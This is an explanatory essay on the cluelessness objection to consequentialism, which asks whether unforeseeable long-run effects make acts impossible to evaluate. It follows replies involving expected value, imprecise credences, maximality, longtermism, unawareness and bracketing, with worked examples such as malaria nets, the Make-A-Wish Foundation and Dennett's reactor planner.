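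The effects partly cancel, since a sum of 80 is small compared with 10,000. But whether an act turned out well depends on the sum itself. If helping the old lady brings a foreseeable benefit of 5 and 10,000 unforeseen effects follow, the total is positive whenever *S* is above −5, which has a probability of about 52%. With a million unforeseen effects, the probability is about 50.2%, so knowing that the act helped someone is almost no evidence that it was for the best.

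Real effects are neither equal in size nor independent. But if good effects tended to produce more good effects, and bad ones more bad, the total would usually be even further from 0. The claim that later effects tend to cancel out earlier ones would need evidence.

### From actual to expected value

Greaves concludes that Lenman is right about actual consequences, since nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another. But a consequentialist can hold that people should choose the act with the highest expected value, and the random walk doesn't change an act's expected value. Each unforeseen effect has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so an act with a foreseeable benefit of 5 has an expected value of 5, however many unforeseen effects follow. On this version of consequentialism, Hitler clearly acted wrongly, because he had every reason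 to expect mass murder to be terrible.

The calculation depends on giving the good and bad possibilities equal probabilities. The usual justification is the principle of indifference, by which possibilities get equal probabilities when there is no more evidence for one than for another. Lenman and many philosophers of probability reject the principle because it can give contradictory probabilities. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover has a single colour. The probability of red is 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if they are ten different colours, including red. The principle gives no reason to prefer one list to the other.

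Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted principle. Someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should surely give heads a probability of 1/2, and medical statisticians often start from similar assumptions when they interpret trials. The old lady's case has an especially clear symmetry. For any story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does.

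This avoids the trouble with the book, because however many versions of the first story someone distinguishes, each has a counterpart in the second. Greaves admits that nobody has worked out exactly when such reasoning is valid. Still, it would be hard to defend being 90% sure, without evidence, that helping old ladies causes dictators. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness, where there is no more reason to expect the unknown effects to favour one act than the other.

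Expected value also changes the problem of Dennett's planner, whose plan brings 10 units of benefit and a 1% risk of a meltdown worth either +5,000 or −5,000. If *q* is the probability that the meltdown would be good overall, the plan's expected value is:

10 + 0.01 × [5,000*q* − 5,000(1 − *q*)] = 10 + 50(2*q* − 1)

When *q* is 0.5, the plan is worth 10, the same as if there were no risk of a meltdown. When *q* is 0.3, it is worth −10. The value is positive whenever *q* is above 0.4, so the planner may still be able to decide without knowing whether a meltdown would do more good than harm. But the planner cannot use the reasoning from the old lady case to assume that *q* is 0.5, because there are particular reasons to think a meltdown would do harm, and they do not mirror the particular reasons to think it would do good. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness.

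### Large benefits and general patterns

Lenman has another objection to relying on expected value. He imagines the Allied commanders on D-Day choosing between two beaches. The future of civilisation may depend on the choice, but they have no military reason to favour either beach. They do know that landing at one of them will break a dog's leg. Expected value therefore favours the other beach, but Lenman thinks the dog gives them only an extremely weak reason to choose it when so much else is at stake.

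Cowen changes the example so that landing at one beach will kill a hundred innocent civilians. The commanders should obviously choose the other beach, even though they know no more than before about which landing would defeat Hitler. So the dog's leg seems a weak reason because it is a small matter, not because of the scale of the war.

Cowen suspects that Lenman's example relies on what he calls the Principle of Roughness. When two options are only roughly equal, a small improvement to one need not make it the better option. Finding one more short piano piece by Beethoven would not settle whether he was greater than Mozart, but finding fifty new symphonies as good as his Fifth probably would. Cowen concludes that because the future is uncertain, people should give more weight to large benefits and less to small ones.

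However, the size of an initial effect is not enough to support a judgement about actual consequences. In the random walk, an initial benefit of 200 leaves the total positive about 98% of the time after 10,000 effects, but only about 58% after a million. Cowen's best example relies on more than size. A terrorist who destroyed Manhattan with a nuclear bomb would kill millions of people and probably make further attacks more likely, so there is reason to expect the longer-term effects to be bad too.

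Joanna Burch-Brown replied to Lenman in 2014 that people can know how certain patterns of action tend to turn out, even when they cannot predict the results of a single act. The random walk shows how this could work. If 10,000 people each bring about a benefit of 5, and 10,000 random effects follow each act, the benefits add up to 50,000, while the random effects typically change the total by only about 8,000. The whole pattern is almost certain to do good, though each act alone is only slightly more likely to do good than harm. This would help Mill's defence of everyday moral rules, but only if the unforeseen effects have no common tendency to be bad.

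### Being right and knowing it

Some consequentialists still hold that an act's actual consequences determine whether it is right, but they do not offer this as a decision procedure, since people may do better by following simple rules. This does not answer Dennett, who objected that consequentialism lacks a decision procedure.

Lenman also asks how a consequentialist would choose the rules. If the best rules are those that would actually lead to the best results, choosing them requires knowing the long-run effects of adopting them, which are just as hard to foresee. The MIT handout suggests that there may be independent reasons to treat expected value as the criterion of rightness itself, since it may fit the subject of morality better. Then no one needs to know the actual long-run results to justify using it.

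The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell rejects Lenman's assumption that an adequate moral theory must guide us. Suppose the gods give someone a box and say that opening it will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one. The person has no idea which, so they have no reason to open it or to leave it shut. It would still be absurd to conclude that the outcome does not matter, and they should want very much to find out more. Chappell thinks we have to decide what matters before we ask whether we can know how to achieve it.

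Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. Most people keep believing in a real world even when a sceptic says they cannot know what it is like. Dorsey thinks consequentialists have no more reason than these people to give up their view just because they cannot know most consequences.

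Chappell and Dorsey give good reasons to think that unknown consequences can matter. But a consequentialist who judges acts by their actual results must still say that nobody can tell whether the Holocaust was wrong. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a strong reason to judge acts by expected value.

### Whether there is anything to know

All these replies assume there is a fact about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Hájek (2024) doubts this in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*. If a person helps an old lady instead of going to the pub, the visit to the pub never happened and has no consequences, so a consequentialist has to ask what its consequences would have been.

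Hájek thinks this question has no full answer if the world contains real chance. Suppose someone would have tossed a coin after the visit. It could have landed either way, so it is not true that it would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails. The same goes for which sperm would have fertilised which egg, and for everything that would have followed.

Determinism does not solve the problem, because "going to the pub" does not specify exactly how the person would have gone. Arriving 17 milliseconds after a given second might lead to a wonderful future, and arriving a millisecond later to a terrible one. No one can control their movements that precisely, so even if God revealed which moment was better, they could not choose it. Hájek calls this "clumsiness". Even an exact arrival time would not determine the future, which also depends on the state of the rest of the world.

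Lenman had wondered in passing whether there might be "nothing here for even God to know". In that case, we might never learn whether the accident was good or bad overall because there is no answer, which would be a different explanation for Dennett's claim about time. The relief valve could have closed in countless slightly different ways, each leading to a different history. If the accident was better than some of these histories and worse than others, there is no single total to discover.

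Hájek's view is controversial, because several philosophers hold that there is always a fact about what would have happened, even if nobody could ever know it. Hájek still thinks consequences matter. He recommends judging an act by its expected value, which does not require a fact about what would have followed. A person's exact arrival time at the pub makes almost no difference to the chance of a future dictator. Hájek therefore reaches the same standard as Greaves, but by a different argument.

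### Whether rival theories escape

Lenman prefers theories that focus on people's character and will. He thinks agents who care about consequences should care about the visible ones. But most rival theories give consequences some weight, and Chappell's box makes it hard to believe that people should be indifferent to consequences they cannot see.

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the problem is worse for theories that treat causing harm as more serious than failing to prevent it. In their main example, a person can earn $1 by shaking a sealed box of magic dice. A low roll will save a life, and a high roll will kill someone. These theories imply that the person should not shake the box, because a chance of saving a life does not make up for a similar chance of killing someone.

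Driving to the supermarket is a similar gamble. The trip changes who is born, and some of the new people will cause fatal accidents while others will prevent them. The average American motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every thousand accidents are fatal. A hundred such motorists would therefore be involved in about one fatal accident over their lifetimes.

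Suppose a theory counts each death a person causes as −2, each death they merely allow as −1, and each life saved as +1. If driving is equally likely to cause a death or save a life, its expected value is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. Staying at home has the same odds but only allows the death, so its expected value is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0. With thousands of such effects, the reasons against driving outweigh any need for milk. MacAskill and Mogensen call this the paralysis argument because the theory seems to require people to do as little as possible.

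A natural reply is that a driver does not count as causing a death when other people's free choices come in between. MacAskill and Mogensen do not think this reply succeeds. The MIT handout considers it on behalf of consequentialism, but suggests that it may depart too far from the spirit of the theory. The reasons to relieve a famine seem equally strong whether a drought or a corrupt government caused it. A theory that already gives moral weight to who does what can adopt the reply more easily, though it then has to explain which intervening events prevent an act from counting as the cause of a death.

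MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-run future. The expected benefits to future people could then outweigh the unforeseen harms an act might cause. This requires evidence that some acts make the distant future better, and the symmetry between imagined dictators provides no such evidence.

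## Malaria charity and the far future: known effects that pull both ways

Helping an old lady across the road could lead to a dictator, but so could not helping her. A donation to a malaria charity lacks this symmetry because people can name some of its long-run effects, and there are serious arguments both that these effects are good and that they are bad. Greaves uses the donation as her main example of complex cluelessness. The problem is especially pressing for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible with their time and money.

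### What a bed net might change

The Against Malaria Foundation pays for insecticide-treated nets, mainly in sub-Saharan Africa. Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) puts the cost of buying and distributing each net at about $4.50. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the foundation saved the life of a child under five for about $4,500.

Greaves points out that such estimates leave out most of what happens afterwards. A child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years and may have children. But parents who expect their children to survive often choose to have fewer. Mogensen cites some studies that found lower fertility offsets the lives saved, and others that found births fall by less than one per death prevented. The studies use different methods, so they are hard to compare.

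Even if researchers settled how malaria charity affects population size, they would still have to decide whether that effect was good. More people put more strain on wild species and natural resources, but larger populations have historically produced more inventions, and some philosophers hold that an extra life worth living is good in itself. Charity may also affect politics. Emily Clough worries that when outsiders pay for health services, citizens put less pressure on their own governments to provide them.

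Greaves gives three conditions for complex cluelessness about a choice between two acts, A and B. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. Some reasons suggest that A's unforeseeable effects would tend to be much better than B's.
2. Other reasons suggest that B's would tend to be much better than A's.
3. It is unclear how to weigh one set of reasons against the other.

"Unforeseeable" here means that nobody can predict the effects with reasonable confidence, even if people can describe them.

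Greaves rejects the reply that the two sets of reasons balance, giving each conclusion a probability of 1/2. The stories about the old lady come in matching pairs, but the argument that the world has too many people concerns ecological strain, while the opposing argument concerns inventions, so the two don't match in the same way. No plausible principle requires a probability of 1/2 whenever the arguments on both sides are inconclusive. For example, a doctor with mixed evidence about a diagnosis may reasonably think it 20% likely.

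The Three Mile Island accident meets the same conditions. The safety reforms are a reason to think it did more good than harm, the coal burned in place of cancelled reactors is a reason to think the opposite, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. Richard the bandit had no such reasons when he spared Hitler's ancestor. The accident also had unpredictable effects like those of Richard's decision, because the evacuation disrupted many people's lives and must have changed which children they conceived. Nobody has grounds to expect those children to be better or worse for the world than the ones they replaced, so this change doesn't affect the accident's expected value, while the reforms and the coal do.

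Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction fails because seemingly simple cases become complex on closer inspection. The old lady may tell her grandchildren about the stranger who helped her. Children who hear such stories may grow up more charitable and join the effective altruism movement, whose long-run effects Greaves finds unclear. It is less plausible that the grandchildren would become charitable because nobody helped her.

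Yim's example makes it hard to be sure that any act is a purely simple case. But one act can have both kinds of effect, as the accident did. The imagined dictators still cancel out in expectation, even if the grandchildren do not. The distinction is therefore still useful for sorting effects, though few acts may be free from complex cluelessness.

### A range of probabilities

Dennett's planner faces the same difficulty. The plan is worth 10 + 50(2*q* − 1), where *q* is the probability that the meltdown would be good overall. At *q* = 0.42 it is worth +2, and at *q* = 0.38 it is worth −2. The decision depends on this small difference in *q*, and nothing in the history of the accident favours one figure over the other.

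Some philosophers would tell the planner to choose a single probability anyway. Greaves takes this view seriously but explores an alternative, imprecise credence, which represents a degree of belief by a range of probabilities. If *q* may be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, the plan's expected value ranges from −10 to +20. Doing nothing has an expected value of 0, so comparing expected values doesn't show which option is better.

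The planner then needs another rule, such as maximality, which permits any option unless some alternative has a higher expected value for every probability in the range. Here it permits both going ahead and doing nothing.

This differs from a tie, which one extra unit of benefit would break. Adding a unit to the plan only moves its range to between −9 and +21, which still doesn't settle which option is better. Under the maximality rule, both choices are permissible, but Greaves thinks the rule misses something about how such choices feel. People choose happily between two equally good options, but many feel deep discomfort about choosing a charity when they can't tell which does more good. She tentatively prefers to say that it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible.

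As before, the uncertain sign matters only if the risk is large enough. If the risk of a meltdown were 0.1% instead of 1%, the plan would be worth between 8 and 11, and the planner should go ahead.

The rule also has a drawback when choices come in sequence. In a problem from the philosopher Adam Elga, one bet pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet reverses these terms. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if the claim's probability may be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet alone is worth between −$2.50 and +$7.50, so the rule allows someone to refuse both and give up a certain $5. A more cautious rule, which ranks options by their lowest expected value, avoids this problem, but Mogensen objects that it requires people to act as if the worst estimate were correct. He claims only that nobody has ruled out maximality, not that it is right.

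### Nets or wishes

Mogensen uses the rule to question a comparison that effective altruists find easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500 per wish. In 2013 it let a boy who had completed treatment for leukaemia spend a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick. Peter Singer argues that people who want to do the most good should pay for malaria nets instead, because saving a life is better than granting a wish.

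Mogensen replies that this is true only if everything else is equal. The nets might slightly change population, economic growth and the pace of technology, and each of these might slightly change the risk of human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that cutting this risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. By that estimate, almost any effect the nets have on extinction risk outweighs the value of saving the child's life.

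If the range of reasonable probabilities includes even one that gives the wish the higher expected value, maximality permits a donor to fund the wish. It also permits funding the nets. Mogensen expects the same result for other leading global health charities. He admits that he cannot prove the range must be this wide, and relies on the intuition that the evidence is poor. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings, but doesn't know how to defend them without understating the uncertainty.

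Adding a third charity to the comparison might help. Someone who worries that nets cause harmful population growth should presumably prefer family planning to both nets and wishes. If every reason for doubting the nets were also a reason to prefer some other charity to both, granting wishes would never be the best option. A stricter rule, which permits only options that are best on some probability in the range, would then exclude it. Mogensen doubts that charities with sufficiently well-proven effects exist for every such worry.

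Perhaps the argument proves too much. Commenting on Pablo Stafforini's online post *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* (2019), Halstead objected that similar reasoning applies to self-interest, yet he would not wander blindly into the road. Max Daniel replied that a person's own future is shorter and easier to correct. Someone can leave a job that turns out badly, but cannot undo the career of a dictator they once saved from drowning.

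Greaves has a related doubt about her own account. Choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children can meet all three of her conditions, yet most people make these choices without being paralysed. She concludes that donors may be making too much of their discomfort, or that it has another cause.

### Aiming at the long run

Longtermists regard improving the long-run future as one of the most important moral priorities. They reply that if distant effects matter most and those of bed nets are unclear, people should choose acts for their distant effects. Greaves recommended this in a 2020 lecture, and suggested reducing the risks of extinction and of a permanent dystopia. Nobody designs bed nets to change the far future, so it would be surprising if their effects on it were obviously good or obviously bad. The long-run effects of preventing extinction are more predictably good, provided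 that future lives would be good on the whole.

Greaves and William MacAskill defended longtermism further in 2021, taking 10²⁴ future people as a conservative estimate. They accepted that imprecise credences might be reasonable, but doubted that any plausible range of probabilities would undermine their case. For instance, they thought no reasonable range would include a probability so low that spending $100 on reducing risks from AI would be expected to save only 0.001 lives.

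Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues that the longtermists have the comparison backwards. He starts by distinguishing sensitive from insensitive causation. A causal link is insensitive if it would hold in many different circumstances, as when pressing a switch lights a lamp, and sensitive if small changes elsewhere would break it. For example, helping the old lady might lead two strangers to meet and have a child, but only because many other details of that day's traffic were exactly as they were.

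Simple cluelessness usually concerns sensitive links, while complex cluelessness usually concerns fairly insensitive ones, because people can give reasons for expecting an effect only if it follows some regular pattern. Friederich allows exceptions. For example, a traveller at an unmarked fork may have no idea which road leads to the harbour, even though the choice reliably determines whether they catch their boat.

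He uses the distinction to divide the worry about malaria nets into three:

- Saving lives in poor countries might generally lead to ecological collapse. Friederich answers that thinkers such as Paul Ehrlich predicted catastrophe decades ago, and that life expectancy, child mortality and extreme poverty have improved since.
- The charity might regularly cause harm where it works. GiveWell looked for insecticide resistance, damage to local net markets, unequal treatment and the loss of skilled workers from other tasks, and judged that none was likely to outweigh the benefits.
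- One particular child might become a brutal military leader. This link is highly sensitive, so Friederich sets it aside as simple cluelessness.

These answers are useful because insensitive effects leave patterns that researchers can study. But they cover decades, while Mogensen's argument concerns tiny changes in extinction risk with consequences over thousands or millions of years. A good record of predicting mosquito resistance provides little evidence about those long-run effects.

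Friederich argues that long-run projects depend on several insensitive links that interact, and that nobody can check the outcome against a past record. Research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, might give governments a way to limit warming, but it might also increase warming by making them less willing to cut emissions. Reducing nuclear arsenals could make a first strike more tempting. Research on dangerous pathogens could prevent a pandemic or cause one. A safety-minded company that tries to lead in AI could speed up development before anyone knows how to make the technology safe.

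Someone may be confident that extinction would be terrible and still not know whether a given project makes it less likely. Daniel thinks some attempts to prevent extinction have positive expected value, but agrees that others could backfire. Friederich's examples show that a long-run aim is not enough for a project to escape complex cluelessness, but they leave open whether the best projects do, since they do not show how often such attempts backfire.

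### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A list of ways to backfire contains only those that somebody has noticed. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, has developed this point into a broader argument about unawareness. It covers both possibilities that nobody has thought of and those that people can describe only roughly, such as "misaligned AIs take over". DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument*, sets out three premises:

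1. To justify preferring one act to another out of impartial concern for everyone, people need grounds to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such grounds.
3. Their understanding of the total consequences of any act is in fact that coarse.

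It follows that impartial concern for consequences never justifies preferring one act to another. This conclusion goes well beyond Mogensen's doubts about charity rankings. DiGiovanni adds that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people.

MacAskill and others reply that unknown effects should cancel out in expectation, since nobody knows whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing this is no reason to think they balance exactly. He adds that discovering one new possibility should change what people expect of the undiscovered ones. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues (2025) argue that there is also no principled way to give a probability to "everything we have not thought of". They therefore favour wide ranges of probabilities, and consider Greaves and MacAskill's confidence about AI unjustified.

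The third premise is the most vulnerable. Richard Ngo objects that people are unaware of many possibilities in ordinary life too, and are presumably not clueless there. DiGiovanni replies that in everyday decisions people understand the mechanisms involved and have a record of success in similar situations. People trying to improve the whole future have neither, and effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions. This is a good reason for lower confidence, but whether it justifies a range wide enough to block every comparison is a matter of judgement, and DiGiovanni concedes that intuitions differ.

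A competition in August 2026 invited critics to attack the argument. It drew 76 essays, but the judges withheld a prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive answer (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*). The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, another author of the bracketing paper, so their verdict is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

Elliott Thornley's winning essay challenges the step from the premises to the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that one charity is worth 10 if population growth is harmful and 0 if it is not, a second is worth the reverse, and a third is worth 4 either way. If the probability that growth is harmful may be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, neither of the first two is better than the third at every probability in that range. But tossing a coin to choose between the first two has an expected worth of 5 whatever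 the probability, which is better than the third. Some preferences are therefore still justified. Clifton found the argument neat but doubted that people could identify such cases in practice. He also thought that being best on one probability was weak support for an act that might look terrible on others.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objects that maximality is too sensitive to the edges of a range. If the planner's *q* runs from 0.41 to 0.9, the plan is worth at least +1 and the planner should go ahead. If the range starts at 0.39, the plan might be worth −1, and maximality no longer settles the choice. Vinding would instead compare the midpoints of the ranges and treat preference as a matter of degree. The original range of −10 to +20 has a midpoint of +5, which mildly favours the plan. Clifton replies that the edges are too vague for such calculations, which is a problem for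 maximality as well.

### Ways to act anyway

The simplest proposal is to judge an action by its near-term value. In the comments on Tremlett and Aldred's announcement of the competition (2026), a user called Arepo suggests acting on measurable effects and giving an expected value of zero to those people cannot assess. Expected value has a good record in short-term decisions, and Arepo sees no difference in principle between these and long-term ones.

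The malaria case is the strongest objection to this. The effects of malaria charity on population are not completely unknown, since there are studies and arguments about them. Counting them as zero would ignore this evidence and assume that they balance out, which the evidence does not establish.

David Thorstad and Mogensen proposed in 2020 that clueless people can reasonably choose by heuristics, simple rules that do not require comparing the expected value of every option. Like Dennett's conversation-stoppers, these rules let people decide in the time they have. The rules also avoid the permissiveness of maximality, which Thorstad and Mogensen consider a reason not to model cluelessness with imprecise credences.

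DiGiovanni objects that a heuristic justifies an act only if there is reason to think the heuristic tracks the act's consequences. Dennett's weather forecasters could trust their aching joints because they learned each day whether their forecasts had been right. A donor who follows the rule "save lives where it is cheapest" can check how many children survive, but not what happens in a thousand years. The rule may still be sensible to live by, but its short-run success doesn't show that it improves the overall consequences.

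Bracketing is the most developed of the three proposals. Kollin and colleagues suggest setting aside the people for whom it is unclear which option is better, and choosing what is best for everyone else. They illustrate it with invented values for Mogensen's two charities. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they do not. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 after a donation to Make-A-Wish, but anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 after one to the malaria charity.

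| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 10 | 0 | −70 to 5 | −60 to 15 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The totals don't show which option is better, because 6 lies between −60 and 15. The nets do better, by 10 to 1, when future generations are set aside. Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing generally favours helping people in the near future over longtermism.

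Setting people aside one at a time can lead to choosing a much worse act. In another of their examples, one act is certain to produce a total benefit of 11 and another a total of 20. Because it is uncertain which of two people would receive most of the benefit, the method ignores both and picks the act worth 11, which is slightly better for a third person. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to look for the largest groups for which a comparison is possible. In this example, that version counts everyone and picks the act worth 20.

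Both versions can also rank three options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, because each comparison sets aside different people. Someone who followed such a ranking might accept a series of trades that left them worse off than when they started. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first excluding plans that ordinary expected value would reject, though they are not confident this is the best solution.

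A more serious difficulty is how to divide up the beneficiaries. DiGiovanni now doubts that the best-motivated versions of bracketing will guide action. A donation to the malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so the method cannot set them all aside, and it is still unclear whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

The same thing can happen with the planner's meltdown. If everyone it might affect counts as a single group, its effect on them is unclear, and bracketing leaves only the plan's 10 units of benefit. But the planner could instead count the people whom safer reactors would protect as one group and the people who would breathe more coal smoke as another. The meltdown is good for the first group and bad for the second, so neither group drops out, and the planner may again have no verdict.
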